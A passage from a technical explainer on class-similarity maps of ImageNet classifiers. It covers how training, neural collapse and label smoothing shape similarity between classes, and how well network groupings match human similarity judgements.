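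When the dots are images, an image's label may differ from the labels around it. *KG-Neighbor* (2026) points out that this mismatch does not show which is correct. The image's label may be wrong, or the image may fit more than one class, and someone has to look at the image to find out.

### A design for 1,000 classes

Even an accurate projection is hard to read with 1,000 classes, because people struggle to tell more than about twelve colours apart. Drawing one dot per class at the average position of its images removes the clutter but hides the variation within each class. If a class has one cluster of images taken indoors and another taken outdoors, its dot may land between them, where there are no images.

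*Concept splatters* (Grossmann, Gröller and Waldner, 2022) uses WordNet to reduce the number of items in the picture. It first projects the images' feature vectors with UMAP. The user then picks a level of the WordNet tree, for example the main kinds of animal, and each concept at that level gets its own colour. For each concept, the program places a small smooth bump at the position of every matching image, adds the bumps together, and outlines the regions where the total is high, which are called splatters. A few typical images beside each splatter show what it contains, and zooming in replaces a concept with more specific ones.

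A concept whose images the network treats alike forms one compact region. Several separate regions suggest that the network has divided the concept by something else, such as the background, or that the concept's label is ambiguous. Two overlapping regions suggest that the network does not distinguish the concepts well. Grossmann and colleagues show why example images are useful, using a smaller dataset of clothing in which ten classes formed only four clusters. Some bags and trousers lay among the dresses, and the pictures suggested that this was because they were all long and narrow. In a qualitative study of the full tool, users found misleading cues, ambiguous labels and likely reasons for confusion.

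The tool is good for raising such suspicions, but it shares the faults of the projection it uses. Grossmann and colleagues chose UMAP partly because they believed it preserves global structure well, whereas Gunaratne and colleagues describe the relative positions of UMAP's clusters as largely arbitrary. UMAP could also split a concept into two regions that the network doesn't separate. Comparing the feature vectors of the two regions directly would show whether the division exists in the network. The tool also groups images only by WordNet's concepts, so classes that share a snowy background would appear as an unexplained overlap between animals and vehicles, and the user would have to notice the snow.

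## How training creates and removes similarity between classes

Nothing in a network's random starting weights makes it treat a husky as more like a wolf than like a lorry. Class similarity appears during training, and enough further training can remove most of it. A map therefore depends on the training recipe and how far training has gone.

### Broad groups come first

In the 2017 Blocks study, Alsallakh and colleagues tabulated AlexNet's confusions at several points in training. At the start, the mistakes were spread evenly over the confusion matrix. After one epoch (one pass through the training images), the blocks for natural things and artefacts were visible. Subgroups emerged inside them during the second epoch, and by the end most remaining mistakes were within narrow groups.

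The layers follow a similar order, from broad groups to narrow ones. The researchers trained a simple linear classifier on the output of each layer and found that early layers separated the broad groups almost as well as the final layer did. Separating narrow groups required the deeper layers, which also took longer to settle. A few visually simple classes were exceptions. For example, the intermediate layers of another network, GoogLeNet, classified ping-pong balls more accurately than its output did.

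Broad groups are also easier to get right by luck, so a high score on them early in training is weak evidence by itself. To control for this, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, converted each ImageNet network's predictions after every epoch into broader WordNet groups and into random groups of the same sizes. They measured how much of its eventual gain over guessing the network had achieved by that point. This share rose at the same rate for the random groups as for the 1,000 individual classes. It rose faster for the WordNet groups, where accuracy was close to its maximum within the early epochs. The networks included ResNets, a MobileNet and a vision transformer, so the pattern is not limited to AlexNet.

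They attribute this to features that related classes share, which appear in more training images and so get stronger sooner. Fur, for example, helps to recognise more than a hundred dog breeds, while a particular ear shape may help with only one.

Alsallakh and colleagues tried to exploit this order. They added branches to AlexNet's convolutional layers and trained them to sort images into groups, starting with three broad ones at the first layer. They removed the branches after training. The error rate on ImageNet fell from 42.6% to 34.3%. They credit the class hierarchy, but the branches also gave the early layers a direct training signal, which they say speeds up learning. Training the same network with random groups would show how much of the gain came from the hierarchy.

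### Neural collapse

After a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, further training can still lower the loss, because the probability it assigns to the correct class is still below one. Papyan and colleagues studied this late phase in three types of convolutional network on seven datasets. They found that four changes happen together and named the combination neural collapse.

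1. The feature vectors of all training images of a class converge on the class mean. Whatever distinguished one husky photograph from another fades from the last layer.
2. The class means, with the overall average subtracted, become equally long, and every pair forms the same angle. It is the widest angle that all pairs can share.
3. Each class weight vector comes to point in the same direction as the centred mean of its class.
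4. The classifier ends up choosing whichever class has the nearest mean.

The second property fixes the angle exactly. Scale the $C$ centred class means to length one and call them $u_1$ to $u_C$. Since they are centred and equally long, they add up to zero. Taking the dot product of that sum with $u_1$ gives 1 for $u_1$ itself and the shared cosine for each of the other $C - 1$ classes:

$$1 + (C-1)\cos\theta = 0, \qquad \cos\theta = -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

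With three classes the cosine is −0.5, which is an angle of 120 degrees. With 1,000 classes it is about −0.001, so any two classes are almost at right angles. A map of the class means would have the same colour in every cell off the diagonal, and so would a map of the weight vectors, which point the same way as the means. Correlating the scores over the training images would not show which classes are similar either, because for any image of a husky the classifier gives all 999 wrong classes the same score.

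Papyan and colleagues conclude that a collapsed network is no more likely to confuse one pair of classes than another. This follows for the regions of feature space that belong to each class, which all have the same shape, but not for new images, since a new photograph of a husky may land partway towards the wolf mean. Studies disagree on whether new images collapse too. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, cite one that found collapse only on training images and another that found it on test images as well. If new images spread out, a confusion matrix or a score correlation computed from them can show groups of classes that are missing from the weights.

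### Why the loss favours equal distances

Cross-entropy ignores how the leftover probability is divided among the wrong classes, but it still makes their scores equal because equal scores leave less total probability for those classes. Suppose a photograph of a dog gets one of these two sets of logits, each of which sums to zero.

| | dog | wolf | truck | Size of the logit vector | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
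| Wolf closer than truck | 4 | 1 | −5 | 6.5 | 0.049 |
| Wolf and truck equal | 4 | −2 | −2 | 4.9 | 0.005 |

The second set has smaller logits but about a tenth of the loss. More generally, Beggas (2026) proves in *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* that among all centred logit vectors of a given size, the one that gives all the wrong classes equal scores has the lowest loss.

The proof concerns scores and does not by itself show that the angles between weight vectors are equal, because different angles can produce the same scores, as the earlier examples of rescaled features showed. Beggas needs the further assumption that the features and weights contribute equally to the scores and are as small as possible. Weight decay pushes them in that direction. The argument does not depend on the content of the images, so similarities between real animals and objects can only delay the process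 or keep it from finishing.

### Why ordinary classifiers keep their groups

*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four conditions under which researchers expect neural collapse. The classes must have equal numbers of images, the labels must be free of noise, training must continue after the error reaches zero, and the number of classes must not exceed the number of features by more than one.

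ImageNet-1k comes close to meeting the first condition. It probably fails the second, because Volkov and colleagues found label errors in the validation set, and the organisers collected the training images in the same way. Whether the third holds depends on the training recipe. Most recipes randomly crop, flip or otherwise alter the training images (augmentation), which makes the images much harder to memorise.

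Classes stay similar when the network still confuses them in training. If it cannot tell two classes' images apart at all, it minimises its loss on them by giving both classes the same score on every image, most simply by giving them the same weight vector. The cosine similarity between their vectors is then 1. As the network learns to separate the two classes, it can move their vectors apart. The equal angles of neural collapse become possible only when the network separates every pair of classes.

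Papyan and colleagues ran their ImageNet experiments under conditions that favour collapse. They used 600 images per class, less than half of the total, without augmentation, and trained for 300 epochs. Their ResNet-152 finished with a test accuracy of 64.5%, slightly down from 65.4% when it first reached zero training error. A smaller ResNet-50 trained with a conventional recipe reaches about 77%. The ImageNet networks in which they observed collapse were therefore much less accurate than the models whose maps people usually want to study.

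More recent measurements also show that collapse is usually partial. Malashin and colleagues found only moderate collapse on ImageNet, and none when they used augmentation. The class means still had some hierarchy at the last epoch, though it was weakening. This fits the late decline in similarity depth that Filus and colleagues measured on Mini-ImageNet. Collapse is also weaker in intermediate layers, according to earlier work cited in *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026), so a map of an intermediate layer may show groups that have faded from the last layer.

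One can check how close a model is to full neural collapse by computing the standard deviation of the cosines between all pairs of class weight vectors, which is zero at full collapse. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) tracks this kind of spread as a practical proxy for collapse. Random vectors of 2,048 numbers have a spread of about 0.022, so a ResNet-50 whose spread is no larger than that has little class structure left in its weights.

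### Whether there is room for 1,000 classes

Some common models have too few features for exact collapse, which requires at least 999 dimensions for 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 has more than that, but ResNet-18 has only 512 and the base-size vision transformer ViT-B has 768. According to *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026), collapse still occurs when there are too many classes for equal angles, but the class means form other shapes.

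In *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023) worked out those shapes for the case where all feature and weight vectors have length one. In their theory, training places the weight vectors so that the smallest distance between any class and the rest is as large as possible. When there are at most twice as many classes as features, one of the best arrangements puts the classes at the ends of perpendicular axes, which form a four-armed cross in two dimensions.

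ResNet-18's 512 dimensions have 512 perpendicular axes with 1,024 ends, enough to give each of 1,000 classes its own end. Between 488 and 500 pairs of classes would then be at opposite ends of the same axis, with a cosine of −1. The other 499,000 or so pairs would have a cosine of exactly 0. Like a map of full collapse, a map of this arrangement would show no similar classes, but about 0.1% of its cells would show classes as opposites.

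ResNet-18 has too few features to place all the ImageNet classes at equal angles, but this shortage does not explain the groups in its map. Some classes must have a positive cosine only when there are more than twice as many classes as features, which for ResNet-18 means more than 1,024 classes. ImageNet has 1,000, so the groups must come from the images and from incomplete training.

Jiang and colleagues tested how classes are assigned to positions that are not all equally far apart. They used an extreme case, a ResNet-18 with only two features and four classes (cat, dog, automobile and truck). The best arrangement is a cross, and the only choice is which class lies opposite the cat. Cat and dog ended up as neighbours in all five training runs. This is limited evidence that training places similar classes together, because cat and dog are neighbours in two of the three possible arrangements,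 so five random choices would give the same result 13% of the time.

The researchers also fixed each arrangement in advance and trained the rest of the network around it. Accuracy was 90.0% with cat opposite dog, and 91.9% and 92.1% with the other two arrangements. The task was therefore slightly easier with similar classes side by side, which favours placing them that way in training when space is short.

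### What survives inside a label

A network can retain information about its images even after it has collapsed by the usual measures. Yang and colleagues paired the ten CIFAR-10 classes without regard to meaning: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until its features formed five tight clusters, as neural collapse predicts.

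Inside each cluster, the two original classes were still separate. To measure this separation, the researchers used t-SNE and a clustering algorithm to divide each merged label in two, without looking at the original classes. They then trained a linear classifier on the feature vectors, with the recovered groups as labels. It classified more than 93% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. This accuracy was measured using the feature vectors and the true test labels, so t-SNE making faint clusters look strong would not inflate it. The separation remained after 1,000 epochs.

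The experiment shows that the small variation left within a label is not random noise, but it does not show whether similarity between labels survives, for example whether "airplane or dog" ends up closer to "bird or horse" than to "deer or truck". A map of the five class means would contain no trace of the hidden classes, because averaging removes them.

In a companion experiment, the team split each of the ten classes at random into two labels, making 20. The features first formed ten clusters, one for each original class, and only later moved towards 20, one for each label. At the end of training, the two halves of a class were still closer together than unrelated labels were. Similarity between labels can therefore persist even when training pushes them apart, at least in the extreme case where two labels cover the same kind of image.

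How well the classes within a label separate also depends on how different they are. With CIFAR-100's official 20 groups as labels, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed, as did crabs and lobsters, while buses and trains separated from the bicycles. When the researchers grouped the 100 classes at random, the classes within each group separated much better. The merged CIFAR-10 pairs also favoured separation because they combined classes that look very different, such as airplanes and dogs. Separation within labels appeared in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG, an older design, and its strength varied with the learning rate and weight decay.

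### Label smoothing

A common training option called label smoothing removes similarity much more directly. It takes a small share $\alpha$ of the correct class's target and spreads it equally over all $K$ classes:

$$t_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here $y_k$ is the ordinary target, 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the correct class has a target of 0.9001 and each wrong class has 0.0001. A network that meets these targets exactly gives every wrong class the same logit, which is $\ln(0.9001/0.0001)$, or about 9.1, lower than the logit of the correct class.

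For the textbook's photograph of a dog, the network gave wolf a probability of 0.06 and turtle almost no probability. The gradient for a class's logit is its probability minus its target, so under ordinary training the turtle gradient is almost zero and the turtle score barely changes. Label smoothing makes the gradient negative for turtle and positive for wolf, so training raises the turtle score and lowers the wolf score until both are 9.1 below the dog score. Neural collapse also leads to equal scores for the wrong classes, but label smoothing pushes them together from the first epoch and continues to do so as the network becomes confident.

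In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) made the effect visible by projecting training and validation images onto the plane through the weight vectors of three classes. For Inception-v4, an ImageNet network, they chose toy poodle, miniature poodle and tench, a fish. Without smoothing, the two poodles formed neighbouring clusters, and images were spread continuously between the poodles and the tench. With smoothing, the clusters tightened and the gradual spread disappeared. Accuracy was 80.9% with and without smoothing. On CIFAR-10, smoothing changed accuracy from 86.8% to 86.7%, and on CIFAR-100 from 72.1% to 72.7%.

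The lost information is useful when a small network learns from a large one's probabilities, as in Hinton's experiments. Müller and colleagues trained two large networks on handwritten digits, one with label smoothing and the other with dropout, another regularisation method. The network trained with label smoothing had a lower error rate, 0.59% against 0.67%. But the small network that learned from it had an error rate of 0.91%, compared with 0.74% for the one that learned from the dropout network.

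Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, dispute how much information label smoothing removes. They repeated the poodle experiment with a ResNet-50 and saw the same tight clusters, which *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) also reports. Shen and colleagues also found that smoothing moved the two poodle clusters further apart. But when they averaged the predicted probabilities over all images of a class, the relations between classes remained. On their account, smoothing mainly erases differences between images of the same class, such as one poodle looking more like a tench than another does.

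This matters for class similarity maps, which are built from averages over many images. Shen and colleagues support the point with a plot of the average probabilities for the first 100 ImageNet classes, but they do not test numerically how well the relations survive. The two accounts are compatible if smoothing shrinks the differences between wrong classes without changing their order. A map of a smoothed model would then have paler blocks in the same places. The network also meets its targets less closely on new images. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, a cluster that was very tight for training images spread out for validation images. Maps computed from validation images should therefore lose less information about class similarity than maps computed from training images.

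### Equal accuracy, different maps

Label smoothing is one of several training choices with this kind of effect. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine training objectives, eight times each. Average accuracy ranged only from 77.0% to 77.9%, but the networks had "dramatically different levels of class separation", meaning how compact the classes are compared with the distances between them. Every objective that gave higher accuracy than ordinary cross-entropy also gave greater class separation.

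The differences appeared only in roughly the last third of the network. Earlier layers represented the images in much the same way whatever the objective. Most maps use the last layer or its scores, so they come from the part of the network most sensitive to the objective.

Class separation is a single number for a whole network, and it could differ between two networks even if the same classes are most alike in both. The direct evidence that individual similarities change comes from only three classes, the poodles and the tench. But the overall strength of grouping clearly varies between equally accurate models. Besides the objective, the ImageNet measurements show that augmentation and the length of training affect it, and *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) shows that the algorithm that updates the weights does too.

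If the block for dogs and wolves is fainter in one model's map than in another's, the first model may distinguish the animals better, or its developers may have used label smoothing. Training both models with the same recipe rules out the second explanation. For published models with different recipes, it is safer to compare the order of the similarities, such as whether wolf is the class closest to husky in both, than their size.

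## Whether the groups match human categories

A map of an ImageNet classifier usually shows the dog breeds as one distinct group, and people would group them together too. At least four things can make a network's groups match human ones, and most of them have little to do with meaning. The match alone therefore doesn't show that the network has learned what a dog is.

### What a group of dog breeds proves

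| Source of the match | Example | Comparison that tests for it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared shape and texture | Huskies and wolves have similar fur and muzzles | Classes that look alike but belong to different categories |
| Shared surroundings | Huskies and dogsleds both appear in snow | The same objects with the background erased or replaced |
| The choice of labels | ImageNet has a separate label for each breed | The same images with different labels, or none |
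| Knowledge learned from text | Captions call both huskies and poodles "dogs" | Networks trained on the same images with and without captions |

Dogs are a poor test case because all four sources predict the same group. Lizards are more informative because they belong to the same category as parrots but may look more like the leaves around them.

The WordNet tree behind ImageNet's labels partly reflects visual similarity. Species that are close together in the tree tend to have similar bodies, so a network that compared only body shapes would still group species in a similar way. Scores against WordNet, such as similarity depth, therefore can't show whether a network groups classes by meaning or by appearance.

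Human judgements are a more direct standard, but people also associate objects that occur together, so a network can match their judgements of such pairs just by learning which objects tend to appear in the same photographs. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) cites a test of 11 networks in which objects that occur together, such as bicycles and helmets, had more similar features than unrelated objects. The similarities also correlated with human ratings.

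### How to compare a network with people

The largest set of human similarity judgements uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Participants see three photographs and pick the one least like the other two. This avoids a problem with numerical ratings, where one person's 7 may be another person's 5. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) reports that the dataset has 4.70 million responses from 12,340 people, which cover less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets.

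Researchers apply the same test to a network by computing the cosine similarity of each pair of feature vectors. The image outside the most similar pair is the odd one out. In the invented matrix from the earlier heatmap, husky and wolf have a similarity of 0.8, husky and dogsled 0.6, and wolf and dogsled 0.3, so the dogsled is the odd one out. The network's score is the share of triplets on which this choice matches a person's.

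Guessing at random gives 33.3%. People disagree about triplets such as knife, table and candelabra, so the highest possible score is about 67.2%, estimated from 1,000 triplets with 25 responses each.

In other experiments, people rate pairs of pictures from 0 to 10, or arrange pictures on a screen so that similar ones lie close together. Both methods produce a full similarity matrix. To compare it with a network's matrix, researchers list each pair once, rank the pairs from most to least similar in both matrices, and correlate the ranks. This is Spearman's rank correlation. If $d$ is the difference between a pair's two ranks and $n$ the number of pairs, then without ties

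$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

| Pair | Network | Rank | People (invented) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| husky, wolf | 0.8 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| dogsled, snowmobile | 0.7 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| husky, dogsled | 0.6 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| wolf, dogsled | 0.3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| husky, snowmobile | 0.2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| wolf, snowmobile | 0.1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Two pairs differ by one rank each, so $\rho = 1 - 12/210$, or about 0.94. Because $\rho$ compares ranks, it doesn't matter that one column holds cosines and the other holds ratings.

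A single broad division can produce a high rank correlation. Suppose half of all pairs match an animal with an artefact, and people rate every one of these as less similar than any pair within either group. A matrix with just two values, a higher one for pairs within a group and a lower one for pairs that cross, would then have a rank correlation of 0.87 with the human ratings. Small groups have little effect on the correlation. Pairs among the 118 dog breeds make up 1.4% of the pairs in an ImageNet matrix, so scrambling their similarities would barely change the result.

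### Better classifiers are not closer to people

Muttenthaler and colleagues (2022) gave the THINGS odd-one-out test to more than 70 networks. A network's accuracy on ImageNet had almost no correlation with how often it agreed with people ($r$ = 0.099). The test's format doesn't explain this, because the correlation was 0.70 when the researchers built the triplets from CIFAR-100's 20 official groups of classes. More accurate networks were therefore better at recovering the official groups, but hardly better at matching human judgements of similarity.

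| Network | Trained on | ImageNet accuracy | Odd-one-out accuracy | After a fitted transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet labels | 56.5% | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 76.9% | 50.9% | 56.0% |
| SimCLR (ResNet-50) | ImageNet without labels | 69.7% | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| CLIP (ViT-L) | Images and captions | 83.9% | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| ViT-G | About 3 billion labelled images | 89.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |

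ResNet-50 scored about halfway between chance and the maximum. The size and design of a network had little effect on the score, but the training objective mattered. Label smoothing, for example, lowered ResNet-50's score from 50.9% to 45.8% while its ImageNet accuracy rose slightly. This fits the earlier evidence that label smoothing weakens the similarities between classes.

For the last column, the researchers fitted a matrix that mixes and rescales the features to match human choices, then tested it on objects left out of the fitting. CLIP gained 14 points. Its features evidently contain much of the information needed to predict human judgements, but plain cosines don't reflect it. The earlier examples of rescaled features showed why this can happen.

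CLIP's result may not be due to its captions, because ViT-G learned from labels instead of captions and did slightly better. Both networks were trained on far more varied images than ImageNet contains, so the comparison can't separate the effect of text from the effect of more data.

The match also varies by topic. Muttenthaler and colleagues sorted the triplets by 45 dimensions that a statistical model had extracted from the human choices. Networks did well on food and animals in general, and poorly on sports equipment and royal objects. On one animal-related dimension, however, the networks trained on ImageNet had the lowest scores before the transformation, even though ImageNet includes many dog breeds.

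### Fine distinctions and broad categories

THINGS triplets are random, so they mix easy and hard comparisons. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) separates the two with a new set of judgements from 473 people. The set uses ImageNet photographs, chosen so that dogs and birds do not dominate, and has three kinds of triplet.

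| Triplet | Networks before retraining | Networks after retraining | One person against the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Three images from one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two images from one class, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

Networks match people's judgements well when two of the images show the same class. They do much worse on broad categories, where a ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels scored 36.1%, barely better than guessing. In this network's feature space, lizards were close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

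This is compatible with the Blocks study, in which fewer than 2% of mistakes crossed between natural things and artefacts, because mistakes depend only on the classes closest to an image. A network can have lizards no closer to parrots than to lorries, and confusion counts would never show this if lizards were far enough from lorries to avoid being confused with them.

The low score may be partly due to how the 2025 study measured similarity. It compared images by the dot product of their feature vectors, which depends on the vectors' lengths, whereas the 2022 study found that cosine similarity nearly always does at least as well as the dot product. But a ViT-B trained on ImageNet scored only 42.0% on THINGS even with cosine similarity, so the choice of measure is unlikely to fully explain the low score.

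### Retraining on human judgements

Millions of human judgements are still too few to retrain a large network directly, so Muttenthaler and colleagues used them to produce more. They began with SigLIP, an image-text network similar to CLIP, and fitted a transformation of its features to the THINGS choices. This raised its odd-one-out accuracy from 44.2% to 61.7%. They then used the adjusted network to compute probabilities for ten million ImageNet triplets and trained other networks to reproduce them.

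The largest gains were on broad categories, where every retrained network scored above 65%. The networks' representations of lizards moved closer to those of other animals and further from those of plants. The networks' uncertainty also became more correlated with people's response times. On broad triplets, the correlation rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51.

The retrained networks score higher on broad categories than the 61.9% for people, but this doesn't mean they are better than people at judging similarity as humans see it, because their choices are compared with a less noisy target. Each person's choices are compared with the majority of four others, while the networks' choices are compared with the majority of all five.

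Retraining also helped with other tasks. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 tests in which a network had to learn each class from a single example. It also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Earlier work had found a trade-off between matching human judgements and keeping features useful for other tasks, but Muttenthaler and colleagues saw almost none.

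These gains are evidence that changing the similarities can change how a network generalises. Comparing existing models cannot provide that evidence. It is less clear how much the human judgements contributed to the gains, because SigLIP had learned from a huge collection of images and captions, and the retrained networks may also have picked up some of that knowledge.

### Robust classifiers disagree with people

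Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool. Developers alter the training images by tiny amounts chosen to change the network's answer, and train it to answer correctly anyway. The resulting networks resemble human vision in some respects, so their category boundaries might also be closer to people's. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tests this on four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers.

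They used an image generator to search for pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. One might favour "lion", for example, and the other "garbage truck". The classes were four animals and four vehicles. They made three pictures for every combination of classifiers and classes, 1,008 in total. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

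On pictures designed to make two classifiers disagree, each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority vote of the other participants matched a participant's choice at least 85% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be 50%, because each person's choice matched exactly one of the two. But a single classifier with human-like boundaries could still have scored about 86%, as the researchers confirmed by simulation.

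A fairer comparison used 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time, a gap of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). More robust classifiers did not agree more closely with participants, though with only 17 networks, a correlation had to be stronger than about 0.48 to be statistically significant.

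More than half of the pictures (576) set an animal against a vehicle. These groups are far apart on a map, and classifiers rarely confuse them in ordinary photographs. Yet for every combination of animal and vehicle, the search found pictures on which the networks disagreed. A wide gap between two groups on a map therefore reflects the images used to make the map and is a poor guide to where the boundary lies for unusual images. Reznik and colleagues did not test ordinary classifiers, so the study doesn't show whether adversarial training brought the boundaries closer to people's.

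### Errors on distorted images

*Do machines fail like humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared human answers with those of 31 models as photographs became harder to recognise. The images came from 16 categories and were arranged in 14 sets, with changes such as blur, noise and low contrast. The models were convolutional networks, vision transformers and vision-language models such as CLIP.

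A certain amount of blur can't be compared directly with a certain amount of noise, so the researchers rated each condition by how much it hurt human accuracy:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

Here $l$ is the log-odds of a correct answer, $\ln(a/(1-a))$ for accuracy $a$. Its mean is $\bar{l}_d$ on distorted images and $\bar{l}_{ud}$ on undistorted ones, and $s_{ud}$ is its standard deviation on undistorted ones. In the researchers' data, $\bar{l}_{ud}$ was 2.14, or about 89% correct, and $s_{ud}$ was 0.28. If a distortion lowers accuracy to 70%, the log-odds fall to 0.85 and the score is −4.6. The researchers grouped the conditions by score and left out the most extreme group, in which people were only guessing.

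They measured agreement in two ways. Error consistency measures whether two observers fail on the same images more often than their accuracies would predict. If both are 80% accurate, they would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of images by chance. If the actual figure is 84%, error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Misclassification agreement, which is closer to what a similarity map shows, covers only the images that both get wrong and measures whether they choose the same wrong label.

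Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks and vision-language models made more human-like errors than vision transformers did. Under severe distortion, vision transformers matched the vision-language models, and convolutional networks made the least human-like errors. The convolutional networks' error consistency with people dropped almost to zero under heavy blur and noise. The effect size of the differences between the three families grew from 3.7 under moderate distortion to 14.9 under severe distortion. No model agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another.

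Human errors depended more on how hard an image was to recognise than on the kind of distortion. Error patterns were 0.60 standard deviations more alike within a difficulty level than between levels, and 0.16 more alike within a kind of distortion than between kinds. Averaging over all difficulty levels, as earlier studies often did, would therefore have hidden the change in ranking.

The families differ in training data as well as design, so Xu and colleagues can't tell which is responsible. The human data are also limited, with four participants per condition. Still, the reversal between convolutional networks and transformers suggests that clear images alone aren't enough to judge which model is more human-like.

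### Groups learned without labels

All of these classifiers learned from labels or captions. In *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network without either. It learned to remove noise from ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. For each image, they averaged each of the 512 channels in the network's middle block to get a feature vector, then clustered the vectors.

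The clusters mostly followed the layout and surroundings of the pictures. One contained athletes and dogs on grass, another sea creatures against blue water, and another various round objects. Dogs were grouped by pose rather than breed, and cars by the direction they faced rather than make. Some neighbours did share a class, as with butterflies. When the researchers started the clustering algorithm from the averages of the ImageNet classes, it still produced similar scene-based groups.

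The paper also reports that the clusters were better separated than the ImageNet classes. This is weak evidence, because the algorithm is designed to produce compact clusters and would tend to give the same result on any network. The paper illustrates the partial overlap between the clusters and the classes but gives no score for it.

Models trained without labels don't always group classes by layout. DINOv2, which also learned without labels, scored 57.4% on broad categories, compared with 36.1% for the ViT-B trained on ImageNet's labels. DINOv2 was trained on more images, which could explain some of the difference, but the training task probably matters too. Removing noise requires information about where everything is in the picture. Networks such as SimCLR instead learn to match differently cropped and recoloured versions of one image, which makes layout and exact colours less useful.

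*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) isolates the effect of labels better by changing only the labels and keeping the same images. The researchers sorted the 1,000 ImageNet classes into eight broad categories and trained a network on those eight labels. This network matched human similarity judgements better than one trained on all 1,000 classes. Fine labels are therefore not needed for human-like broad groups, and may make the match worse. But the eight categories were human ones, so some of the measured agreement came from the training labels.

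### Understanding or visual statistics

Text alone can also produce human-like groups. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes an experiment by Du and colleagues in which ChatGPT-3.5, a language model, made odd-one-out choices for the 1,854 THINGS objects. The resulting similarities aligned strongly with those from human choices. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared seven language models with versions trained further on images. The rank correlation between their concept similarities and WordNet was about 0.4 for both versions. A map of CLIP built from its text vectors could therefore show sensible groups that depend little on its image network.

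The case that networks trained only on images capture more than surface resemblance rests on findings such as those in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026). The study broke vision models' features into dimensions and asked people whether each one reflected meaning, appearance or both. It then used either WordNet or visual features to predict how strongly each object scored on each dimension. When a random dimension that people linked to meaning was compared with a random one that they did not, the WordNet predictions were more accurate for the first 82% of the time. For the predictions from visual features, the figure was 45%, no better than chance.

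This shows that the visual features tested don't account for the groups. More complex visual features might, since members of a category often share parts and proportions that are hard to capture with a simple measure. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that networks with different designs, tasks and training data learn many of the same dimensions, and that these shared dimensions are the most similar to activity in the human brain. Regularities in natural photographs could plausibly explain both findings without the networks understanding categories.

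The two views make different predictions when appearance and category conflict. A network that groups by category should place lizards close to parrots. One that groups by appearance should place them close to classes that share their texture and background, as the ViT-B classifier did before retraining. Visual statistics are therefore the better explanation of the tidy groups in ordinary ImageNet classifiers. But learning visual statistics doesn't always produce the same groups. The denoising network also learned them and grouped dogs by pose, because the regularities a network learns depend on its training task.

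Agreement with people is an imperfect test of understanding, because people also judge similarity partly by colour and pattern. Tests of human likeness can also disagree about which networks are most like people. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023), networks that learned categories in a more human-like way tended to score higher on the THINGS test ($\rho$ = 0.54) but lower on a test of whether they used the same parts of an image as people ($\rho$ = −0.48).

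## Using the maps to find bad labels and incidental cues

Two classes with quite different meanings can be close on a map. Sometimes this is because of bad labels, for example when both classes contain the same kind of object. In other cases the classifier relies on something the images share besides the objects, such as water or the colour green. Researchers can use the map to find pairs worth checking, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

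### From a suspicious pair to a test

The search has four steps.

1. Find a pair or group of classes that is closer than its meaning suggests.
2. Look at the images responsible for the closeness.
3. Form a hypothesis about the cue that the classes share.
4. Change that cue, leave everything else alone, and measure the effect on the scores.

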